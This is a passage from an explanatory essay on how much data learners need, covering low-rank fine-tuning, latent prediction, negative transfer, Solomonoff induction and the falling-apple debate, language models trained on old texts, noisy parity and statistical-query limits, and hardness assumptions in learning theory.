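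Fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a new task, divides the work in the same way. One common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them, which only has to capture how the new task differs from what the model can already do. Lotfi and colleagues note that this method can reduce the number of trainable parameters in the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, from 175 billion to about 17.5 million.

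During in-context learning, a model learns from material in its input without changing its parameters, so the input only has to identify a task the model can already perform. If earlier training has left 32 equally likely candidates, 5 bits of information are enough to identify one, and a few well-chosen examples could supply them. This would explain how a model trained on trillions of tokens can learn a task from three examples.

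The input does have to contain those bits. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) give the example of patients who report pain to a language model on a ten-point scale. Two patients whose pain differs slightly may both report a 7, and the model has to give them the same answer even if they need different doses. More training data would not help, because the missing information is about each patient, but a longer description or a photograph might.

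### Learning from one's own representations

A learner can also build on what it has already learned from the same data. A network can hide part of its input and learn to predict its own internal representations of the hidden part, called latents, instead of predicting tokens. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) calculates how many examples each approach needs to learn an artificial language.

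Each sentence in the language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a short group of symbols from the level below, and each of those is replaced in the same way, for L rounds in total. Every level has v symbols, and each symbol has k possible replacements (the paper calls this number m). For example, the symbol α can become aab or aba, and the symbol a, one level lower, can become 000 or 101. The learner sees only the bottom row and has to work out the hidden levels.

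It can do so because 000 and 101 are synonyms. They come from the same parent, so they appear in the same surroundings, and a learner that notices this can group them as *a*. But the evidence is statistical, and it gets weaker with distance. Each rule the learner hasn't yet worked out on the path between a group and what the learner is predicting multiplies the number of examples needed by *k*.

For a learner that predicts tokens, the target always sits on the bottom row, so the path gets longer at each level. Recovering the hidden levels takes a number of examples that grows as

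v × k^(L+1)

A learner that predicts its own latents can treat each level, once it has found it, as the new bottom row. The path is then always three rules long, and the number of examples grows as

v × k³

The same sentences can be used for every level. With v = k = 10 and four levels, the formulas give 1,000,000 for tokens and 10,000 for latents. With seven levels, the figure for tokens rises to 1,000,000,000, while the figure for latents stays at 10,000. Both formulas leave out constants, and the one for latents also leaves out a logarithmic factor.

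Korchinski and colleagues proved the second rate for an algorithm that groups synonyms level by level, assuming that the permitted groups are about equally common and that different parents have distinguishable surroundings. The proof covers all the hidden levels except the top symbol. They then ran three experiments in which they varied k and measured how fast the number of examples needed grew with it. The theory predicts an exponent of 3.

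| Learner | Levels | Measured exponent of k |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping algorithm | 5 | 3.1 |
| Stack of small networks, one per hidden level | 4 | 2.9 |
| data2vec, an existing method for predicting latents | 4 | 2.8 |

The uncertainty is 0.3 to 0.4 in each case. The number of examples the stack of networks needed didn't change as the language went from three levels to seven. Networks the same size as the data2vec network, trained to fill in missing tokens, followed the steeper token formula. Korchinski and colleagues don't have a full proof for data2vec itself. Their explanation rests on two assumptions about training, and they checked one of them numerically.

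Both kinds of learner study the same sentences, so the exponential number of examples needed for token prediction reflects the training method and isn't a lower bound for the problem. If real text behaved similarly, language models would need much of their current training data only because of how they are trained. That is a big assumption, because the artificial language has a fixed structure, no ambiguity, and no rules that apply to their own output, as when one clause sits inside another. Korchinski and colleagues propose a direct comparison with next-token prediction as the training set grows, but they haven't carried it out.

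### When the prior is wrong

The email company needed only 69 extra examples for a user whose list it had not expected. A trained network may need more, because it first has to unlearn some of what it learned before. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier training makes a learner worse at a new task than if it had started from scratch.

In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) found that pre-training in cosmology can reduce the number of simulations a network needs, but can also hurt its performance, an effect called negative transfer. They trained networks to infer the properties of a simulated universe from how its matter clumps at different scales. They first used 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model, in which neutrinos have no mass, then fine-tuned the networks on a much smaller set in which neutrinos have mass.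 They wanted to need fewer simulations with massive neutrinos because these take a lot of computation.

With an ordinary measure of clumping, the pretrained networks needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach a given total error, but most of that gain was on properties already covered in pretraining. Pretraining helped little or not at all with the neutrino mass, which was the new physics.

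They also tried a second measure, which is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this measure, pretrained networks were worse than networks without pretraining at estimating both neutrino mass and the overall clumpiness of matter, especially when new simulations were scarce. Massive neutrinos smooth out matter at small scales. The networks had learned from the standard simulations to use small-scale structure to estimate overall clumpiness, so they attributed the neutrinos' effect to a change in clumpiness. An analysis of a network fine-tuned on just 50 new simulations showed that it was now using small-scale structure to estimate neutrino mass and had to estimate clumpiness from other information.

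Whether pretraining helped depended on how strongly it constrained the network. The best design included a spare output during pretraining, later used for the neutrino mass, and left all the parameters free to change. Even with that freedom, its total error across all properties was lower than that of a network trained from scratch. Krishnaraj and colleagues also tried freezing the pretrained network, which turned its preference for the standard model into a restriction, and training a new component on top. The total error was then higher than with no pretraining.

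Designers may be able to limit the damage from a misleading prior. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu et al., 2026) presents a method that protected performance in experiments on images, text and tables, including cases with noisy labels and cases where the new data differed from the old. If the protection holds in general, a learner with a misleading prior would need about as many examples as one starting from scratch.

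## How much could an ideal reasoner learn from a few observations?

A learner with the best possible prior knowledge and unlimited computing power would need fewer observations than any real system. A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a well-known claim in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He says general relativity might rank below Newton's mechanics at that point but would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

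In the story, the people of a much cleverer Earth see stars flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After a month and a half they have a single picture made of 4,194,304 bits, and they have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. From the second picture they can tell that the objects shown are in a five-dimensional space, and from the third they learn how those objects accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, so human performance is a poor guide to how much can be learned from evidence.

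The argument for the apple claim is roughly that a reasoner with enough computing power could list possible laws of physics before seeing anything, because mathematics needs no observations. Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it for gravity. The real laws are fairly simple, so they would come early in the list. One frame gives the apple's position, a second gives its speed, and a third gives its acceleration. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. However, some constant acceleration fits any three positions, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant.

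Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what data can reveal. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, repeated bits add nothing, and a bit unrelated to some quantity carries no information about it. By this count, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it needs about 1,000 perfectly informative bits to become as likely as not. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits. That is more than enough, so the dispute is about how many of them carry information about gravity.

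### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats everything the reasoner observes as one long string of bits. The hypotheses are all the programs that give a probability for each next bit, and a program b bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, as in the Occam bound. The reasoner forecasts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the programs' forecasts. When the bit arrives, the reasoner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit, so programs that forecast badly lose influence.

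Solomonoff later proved a limit on this reasoner's errors. Suppose the shortest program that gives the true probabilities is K bits long. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and q the reasoner's forecast. The expected value of (p − q)², added up over every bit of an endless string, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K

The proof has three steps.

1. The true program is part of the average, with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The reasoner therefore gives every string at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability.
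2. The surprise of a string is the logarithm of one over its probability. By step 1, the reasoner's total surprise exceeds the true program's by at most K bits, which is K ln 2 in natural logarithms.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, (p − q)² is at most half the extra surprise to be expected on that bit. Adding up over all the bits gives the bound.

For K = 1,000, the total is at most about 347. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so however long the string is, the reasoner can expect to be wrong by that much on at most about 34,700 bits, which is less than half a percent of the bits in one webcam frame.

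This supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because K has to cover the whole process that produces the video, including the apple, the lighting, the camera and its direction as well as the laws of physics. Nobody knows how large K is for a real video, but it is probably far larger than the length of the laws. The bound also limits only the total error, so errors could continue past the third frame. And nobody can run the method, because that would require working out which programs will ever produce a next forecast, which by Turing's result no program can do in every case.

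An ideal reasoner could make perfect forecasts without identifying the true theory. Suppose Newton's mechanics and general relativity gave the same forecast for every pixel, and the Newtonian program was 20 bits shorter. The reasoner would start by giving Newton's mechanics about a million times (2²⁰) the weight of general relativity. After a thousand frames that ratio would be unchanged, because each frame multiplies both weights by the same number. In reality the two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom over the two centimetres that the apple falls in three frames.

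Solomonoff's reasoner considers every computable theory, including general relativity, before it sees the first frame, so "under direct consideration" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The frames matter only if they make a theory more probable relative to its rivals.

### Too many possible worlds

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal takes Yudkowsky to claim that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the reasoner's list, and that one frame of an apple plus one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious. But as titotal points out, a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations, so what matters is whether the reasoner knows enough to use them.

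The two agree that the first few frames rule out a huge number of possible worlds. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple might be enough to infer that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. Each later frame adds less, and frame 21 contains little that the first 20 did not. More pixels don't necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more information than a cheap one.

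In many of the remaining worlds, the apple falls for some other reason. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation is harder to believe from three frames, because it requires an object out of sight that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. A reasoner that guessed it still couldn't tell whether the pull weakens with the square of the distance or the cube, because even if the apple fell a whole metre, the Earth's pull on it would change by only about three parts in ten million.

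A second apple could even mislead the reasoner. The two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. For an observer who doesn't know about the Earth, that is evidence against a force between masses. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds each would move only about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case that kept out draughts to measure such a force. Evidence for general relativity was even harder to get, and came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and from starlight that the Sun bends by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

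The physicist's own pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no reasoner, however intelligent, could have correctly deduced either theory from the pictures.

I think these arguments show that three frames can't make a reasoner sure of Newton's law, let alone general relativity, but they don't settle whether it would think of general relativity. The spaceship counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because no experiment inside a small enough spaceship can distinguish its acceleration from gravity, and Einstein built general relativity on that fact. A reasoner that noticed it couldn't rule out the spaceship would have a reason to look for a theory that treats acceleration and gravity alike.

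### Maximum inference and practical inference

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a computer scientist, agrees with titotal about the apple but doubts that anything could be superintelligent and know nothing about the world. Its central idea is that any data have a maximum inference, the most anyone could conclude from them given infinite time. Suppose a stranger has three siblings, and you learn that the first is male and the second is female. You can't work out the sex of the third, however clever you are, because the data don't contain that information.

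Practical inference falls well short of this maximum. Even assuming that three frames contain enough information to determine the law of gravity, the essayist expects no superintelligence to find it. Each step in a discovery depends on earlier ones, as exponentiation depends on multiplication, and there must be some minimum number of steps. A system that appears to skip a few must already have the knowledge that lets it do so. For some problems, the data determine an answer that no known method could compute within the lifetime of the universe.

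Intelligent systems get around this by storing what they have worked out. A child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the table for single digits, and then uses the table to multiply longer numbers. Some stored patterns are also useful for very different tasks from the ones the system learned them on. GPT-2, an early language model, can identify images reasonably well with few changes to what it learned from text.

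The essayist accepts that a superintelligence could start with an inductive bias suited to discovering gravity, but regards such a bias as a form of knowledge. If a random network happened, by extreme luck, to have exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one, it would know everything the trained network knows without having learned it. In practice, such knowledge has to come from somewhere. Human designers have been bad at supplying it, and in computer vision, systems that learned their own features replaced those with hand-written ones. If another superintelligence supplied it, that system would have needed a source too. The essayist strongly believes that superintelligence is possible, but concludes that training an AI must be slow and wasteful.

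Several commenters on the essay disagreed. One asked what "slow" was being compared with, and pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, which limits how much knowledge people can inherit. If that little is enough, engineers might one day build similar knowledge into a machine. The essayist conceded that learning systems might be able to be smaller than the essay had envisaged, but replied that the process of turning DNA into a brain is complicated and may add information.

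Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence need not settle on one theory. It could keep millions of candidate theories in memory, weight them by probability and act on the weighted result. It could then use the fact that objects fall before it had a coherent theory of gravity. The essayist replied that the system would still have to construct those millions of candidates, which takes processing.

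AlphaZero is harder to reconcile with the essay. This DeepMind program starts with only the rules of a board game and learns by playing against itself. A commenter recalled that it could teach itself superhuman chess in an afternoon, rediscovering some 400 years of human theory. Elsewhere in the discussion, the essayist counted several million games of Go as a lot of processing. That is fair, since a fast machine can do a lot of computation in an afternoon, but it weakens the essay's conclusion to one the same commenter proposed, that a learner needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation. The example doesn't carry over directly to physics, because the rules of chess are enough to generate valid games, whereas simulating gravity accurately requires already knowing the law.

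The objection I find most convincing is that the limits may be far above human performance. One commenter agreed that learning has limits but expected them to be "surprisingly high". The commenter noted that multiplication also has a theoretical speed limit, but still wouldn't bet on all of humanity against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, in a multiplication contest. The essayist admits that nobody has defined "discover gravity" precisely enough to count the steps, and that the number might be quite small. The essay makes a good case that a limit exists but doesn't estimate where it is.

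### Tests with a historical cutoff

A more practical test gives the reasoner a body of existing human knowledge instead of three pictures. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

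This is a much smaller leap than the one from the apple. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, and they knew of the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

Ordinary language models can't take the test because they have read the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how much this helps. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model considered five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented, and had to identify which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names, and in 48 percent, no better than guessing, when the experimenters had replaced them. The exception was relativity,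 which the model got right every time even without the names because one of the formulas is recognisable from its algebra.

Several researchers have therefore trained models on old texts alone. Michael Hla's model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens written before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without following the physics.

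Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues trained Talkie-1930, a model with a 1930 cutoff, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and they found that old documents often have wrong dates or scanning errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cutoff, scores 1.24 on earlier text and 1.60 on later text, an increase of 30 percent. For Talkie-1930, the increase is 41 percent. Later text is clearly less familiar to both models, but these averages wouldn't reveal a few leaked facts, which might be enough to matter in physics.

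These models' failures are weak evidence about an ideal reasoner, because the models know so little of what people knew at the time. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, Talkie-1930 assigned the most accurate probabilities to period answers. But its instruction-tuned version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Part of the problem is the shortage of old text. Ten trillion tokens, the low end of Patel's estimate for leading models, is about 450 times what Hla used.

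Another experiment avoided that shortage. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something about orbits but inferred different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. Unlike three frames of an apple, these data came from many systems that shared one simple law, so a reasoner that strongly preferred short programs would have favoured a single law for all the systems over a separate law for each. Practical inference seems to have fallen short here of what an ideal reasoner could have learned.

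Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models can generalise from many cases and derive theorems from premises, but are structurally unable to invent a new explanation. On this view, general relativity required such an invention, because Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and deduction can't supply its own premises. Solomonoff's reasoner doesn't need to invent explanations, because its list already includes every computable one. Scarce data only leave it unsure which to believe.

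For real systems the question is empirical, and new evidence has appeared since Zahavy wrote in January 2026. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force. The AI also drew on existing mathematics, but so did Einstein, who used Riemann's geometry in general relativity.

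## If the data suffice, can computation still prevent learning?

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner weighs every program with unlimited computation. A real learner has limited time, and for some patterns, finding the pattern in that time is far harder than collecting enough examples to identify it.

Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits. Someone has secretly picked some of the 100 positions, and each string's label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of 1s in those positions. Each position is either in the secret set or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁰. By the bit-counting argument, a learner needs at least 100 labels to tell them apart.

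If all the labels are correct, barely more examples are enough, because each one works as an equation. If a string has 1s only at positions 3, 8 and 41 and its label is odd, the secret set contains either exactly one or all three of those positions. Adding two such equations, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, gives another true equation, so the learner can cancel positions one at a time, as when solving simultaneous equations. This method, called Gaussian elimination, finds the rule from 110 random examples more than 99.9 percent of the time, in about a million elementary steps.

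### When some labels are wrong

If noise flips each label with a probability of 10 percent, a label carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so about 190 labels contain the 100 bits the learner needs. The learner needs slightly more labels to be reliably right. With 240 examples, the true rule disagrees with about 24 labels and a typical wrong rule with about 120. More than 95 percent of the time, no wrong rule fits the labels as well as the true one. The obvious way to find the true rule is to test all 10³⁰ possible rules, but a computer that tested a billion billion rules a second would take 40,000 years.

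Elimination breaks down because adding equations also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if noise flips each label with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

For η = 0.1, a single label is right 90 percent of the time, and a sum of two labels is right 82 percent of the time. Elimination needs to sum about 50 examples to isolate one position, and the resulting label is right 50.0007 percent of the time.

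A learner can get around this by repeated guessing. It picks 100 independent examples at random, solves the equations as if noise had flipped none of them, and checks the answer against the remaining examples, repeating until an answer passes. The chance of picking a clean set is about one in a million from a pool of 240 examples and about one in 70,000 from a pool of 1,000, so extra data make the search faster. An ordinary laptop can run a million tries, so the 100-bit problem is easy in practice at this noise level.

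The problem gets much harder as strings get longer, because the chance of a clean set shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. For strings of 1,000 bits, about 1,900 labels carry enough information, but the chance that 1,000 examples are all clean is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Theorists call this a statistical-computational gap, the difference between the number of examples that suffice in principle and the number that any known fast algorithm needs.

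### Paying for speed with data

Blum and colleagues found a way to isolate a position with a much shorter sum. One version divides each 100-bit string into five blocks of 20 bits.

1. Collect about 5.2 million examples and group them by their last block. There are at most 2²⁰ (1,048,576) groups.
2. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The last block cancels, because everything in the group had the same one.
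3. Do the same for the next three blocks. About a million strings remain, with 1s only in the first block, and each is the sum of 16 original examples.
4. Look for a string whose only 1 is in the first position. There is about a 63 percent chance of finding one, and its label indicates whether that position belongs to the secret set.

That label is right 51.4 percent of the time, so the learner repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote. To be 99.9 percent sure about one position, the learner needs about 12,000 votes and 100 billion examples. It can reuse the same examples for the other positions.

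For this problem, guessing clean sets takes much less computation than Blum and colleagues' algorithm. But the time and data the algorithm needs grow as 2^O(n/log n) for n bits, more slowly than the exponential time needed for guessing, so the algorithm is faster when n is large enough. With more noise, it becomes faster at a smaller n. If noise flips 40 percent of the labels in the 100-bit problem, guessing takes about 10²² tries, while a version of the algorithm with three blocks needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ examples.

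The data contain even shorter sums. Among the 5.2 million examples, about 26 sets of five should add up to the target string, and a sum of five labels is right 66 percent of the time. But finding these sets is another search problem. Blum and colleagues point out that a fast way to get close to the shortest sum would reduce the running time to 2^O(√n).

### Changing the form of the answer

Sometimes a learner can avoid a hard search by expressing its answer in a different form. A spam filter, for example, might have three lists of conditions, where each condition requires a certain word to be present or absent, and discard any message that meets every condition on at least one list. Theorists call such a rule a 3-term DNF. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning these rules is NP-hard if the learner has to answer with three lists. A fast learner with that restriction would give fast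 randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

However, the same filter can also be described using trios of conditions, with one condition taken from each list. It bins a message exactly when the message meets at least one condition in every such trio. With 100 words, there are 200 conditions and about 1.3 million possible trios. The learner starts by requiring a message to meet at least one condition in every possible trio, then drops any trio for which some spam message meets none of the conditions. This method, which also worked for the filter with 1,000 candidate words, is fast.

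This approach needs more data. For the usual 1 percent error and 95 percent confidence, the formula for finite classes shows that about 33,000 examples are enough to learn a three-list rule if computing time doesn't matter, but it gives more than 90 million for the larger class of all rules made from trios. The learner avoids the hard search by considering many more rules than it needs to, and it uses the extra examples to eliminate them.

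### Learners that see only averages

Gaussian elimination and Blum and colleagues' algorithm both combine individual examples, but many other learners use only averages. Michael Kearns described these learners in the statistical query model. The learner names a property of labelled examples, such as "bit 7 is 1 and the label is odd", and receives the share of examples with that property, accurate to within a tolerance τ, without seeing any examples itself. A learner with real data can answer its own query by averaging over about 1/τ² examples. The model was useful because any algorithm that works this way also tolerates random label noise. Kalavasis and colleagues note that it also covers most well-known machine-learning algorithms.

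Such learners fail on parity rules even when the labels are perfect. On random strings, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time. A learner that has found 49 of the 50 positions in the secret set is therefore still right only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't improve as it gets closer and can't be used to measure its progress.

More elaborate queries don't help. For any property, the squares of its correlations with the 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules add up to no more than a fixed total, so at most 2,500 of the rules can move the answer to a query by more than 0.01 from what it would be if the labels were coin flips. With a tolerance of 0.01, the answer "the same as for coin flips" therefore eliminates at most 2,500 rules, and the learner may need about 5 × 10²⁶ queries. Blum and colleagues also proved that if a class of patterns can't be learned even slightly better than by guessing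 with queries about single examples, it still can't be with queries about groups of up to about log n examples.

This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to one type of learner. Gaussian elimination, which is outside that type, solves the noiseless case in a fraction of a second.

### What this means for gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. At each step they take a batch of examples, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, and adjust the weights accordingly. Each calculation averages over examples, so gradient descent is close to a statistical query learner. If the gradients contain a constant amount of noise, the statistical query bounds apply to gradient descent on any network design.

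*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this on sparse parities, where only k of the n bits matter. Sparse rules are much easier to find. If 10 of 100 bits matter instead of 3, the number of candidate sets rises from 161,700 to about 17 trillion, but the minimum number of noiseless labels rises only from 18 to 44. In general, about k log n examples are enough, but a statistical query learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries.

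Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on parities of k bits in strings of n bits, with k from 2 to 4 and n from 10 to 30. Every design could learn all of these parities perfectly within 100,000 steps, though in some settings only a minority of attempts succeeded. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, so gradient descent came fairly close to the limit for learners of its type. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster than this.

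During training, the error usually stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell suddenly. In a million trials, no network solved the problem much earlier than usual, whereas a random search would have succeeded early in some of them. Barak and colleagues traced the delay to a small difference between the gradients for weights attached to the relevant bits and those for the other weights. The effect of this difference builds up long before it changes the error, so a flat error curve is poor evidence that a network is learning nothing.

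### Why patterns built in steps are easier

A network learns a pattern much more easily when finding part of it already improves predictions. Suppose the quantity to be predicted is the sum of three scores, each +1 or −1, given by bit 1, the parity of bits 1 and 2, and the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. Bit 1 affects the average on its own, so the learner can find it by checking each of the 100 bits separately. It can then find bit 2 by checking the parity of bit 1 with each of the other 99, and bit 3 by checking the parity of bits 1 and 2 with each of the remaining 98, for a total of 297 candidates. If the label were just the parity of all three bits, no single bit or pair would help predict it, and the learner would have to search 161,700 sets of three.

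Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a number they call the leap. Roughly, it is the largest number of new inputs that a learner has to discover at once. The three-score pattern has a leap of 1, and the plain parity of three bits has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for a pattern involving only a few of d inputs, training time grows as

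d^max(leap, 2)

apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and constants left out, this gives 10,000 for the three-score pattern and a million for the plain parity. If the same staircase had ten steps it would still give 10,000, whereas a plain parity of ten bits would give 10²⁰. They proved a version of the conjecture for some patterns and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about training. In that proof the network finds the relevant inputs in sequence, with a plateau before each discovery.

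The artificial language that Korchinski and colleagues studied has a similar advantage, because a learner can use each level it works out to find the next. Both results suggest that how hard a pattern is to learn depends less on how complicated it is than on whether its parts are useful on their own.

### What the hardness results rest on

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard for every algorithm. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find the parity rule that best fits the data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a stronger connection. If NP problems were merely easy on average, a fast learner could come close to the best rule that any small circuit can compute, for a wide range of data distributions. Because P versus NP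 remains open, most hardness results in learning theory have to assume that some other problem is hard.

| What the result assumes | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Averages can't reveal a long parity rule | Proved |
| NP has no fast randomised algorithms | Learning a three-list filter in its own form is hard | Assumption still open |
| Random logic formulas are hard to refute | Learning filters with many lists is hard in any form | Assumption still open |
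| Noisy equations are hard to solve | Learning decision trees is hard in any form | Assumption still open, with new attacks on special cases |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Certain running-time bounds for decision trees | Assumption false |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the essential part of the new running time as

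2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The stronger version of the hypothesis, which covers conditions on more than three variables, is also false. At practical sizes, the algorithm reduces the exponent only slightly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97n. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses in its argument.

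Several learning results lost their support. Koch, Strassle and Tan had used a randomised form of the hypothesis in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) to study decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits, and juntas, which are rules that depend on only a few bits. According to Bshouty's summary of the result in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (2023), no learner that answers in the form of lists can learn trees of size s on n bits in time n^(log log s), up to smaller factors.

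Other results used Gap-ETH, a stronger assumption that the refutation of the original also rules out. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) uses it to prove a lower bound for classifiers that have to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) uses Gap-ETH for some results and, for others, a weaker assumption that the refutation leaves open.

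The refutation also affects part of *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025). The paper constructs classes that a learner with exponential time can learn from about 1/ε examples. If NP has no fast randomised algorithms, no fast learner can learn these classes from a number of examples proportional to log n, and this result still holds. A stronger result, that even a learner with a certain exponential amount of time needs a number of examples proportional to n, depended on the refuted hypothesis.

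A result that has lost its support may still be true, as Computational Complexity stresses. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose falling back on a hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are much slower than that. Brunner and colleagues show that many old lower bounds, including bounds on randomised algorithms, still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Their list includes problems about graphs and logic but none about learning, so theorists still have to check whether the learning results can be recovered in the same way.

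Results that assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists are safer, because the new algorithms take much longer than polynomial time. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) gives one such result for filters with many lists, assuming that no fast algorithm can prove that typical random formulas have no solution.

### New attacks on the cryptographic assumptions

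Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, has since based the hardness of learning decision trees on a different problem, learning with errors (LWE), which supports much of modern cryptography. LWE resembles noisy parity, except that the arithmetic uses a modulus larger than 2 and the noise adds a small random error to each equation. If no algorithm can distinguish such equations from random ones in less than exponential time, as Vardi assumes, then no polynomial-time learner can learn decision trees with up to N leaves on N bits. The best known algorithm takes time N^O(log N), and the same assumption rules out anything much faster. Unlike Koch, Strassle and Tan's bound, this one applies to learners that may answer in any form.

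On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a method, found by an internal Claude model, that in theory solves a structured version of LWE faster on a quantum computer. According to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026), a group of cryptographers called it "galactic", meaning it would need absurd amounts of computation at the sizes in use. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but thinks nobody should dismiss the breakthrough. The method doesn't contradict Vardi's assumption, which is about LWE without the extra structure on ordinary computers. But one reason to believe the assumption is that it follows if certain general lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and progress on solving those problems would weaken that reason.

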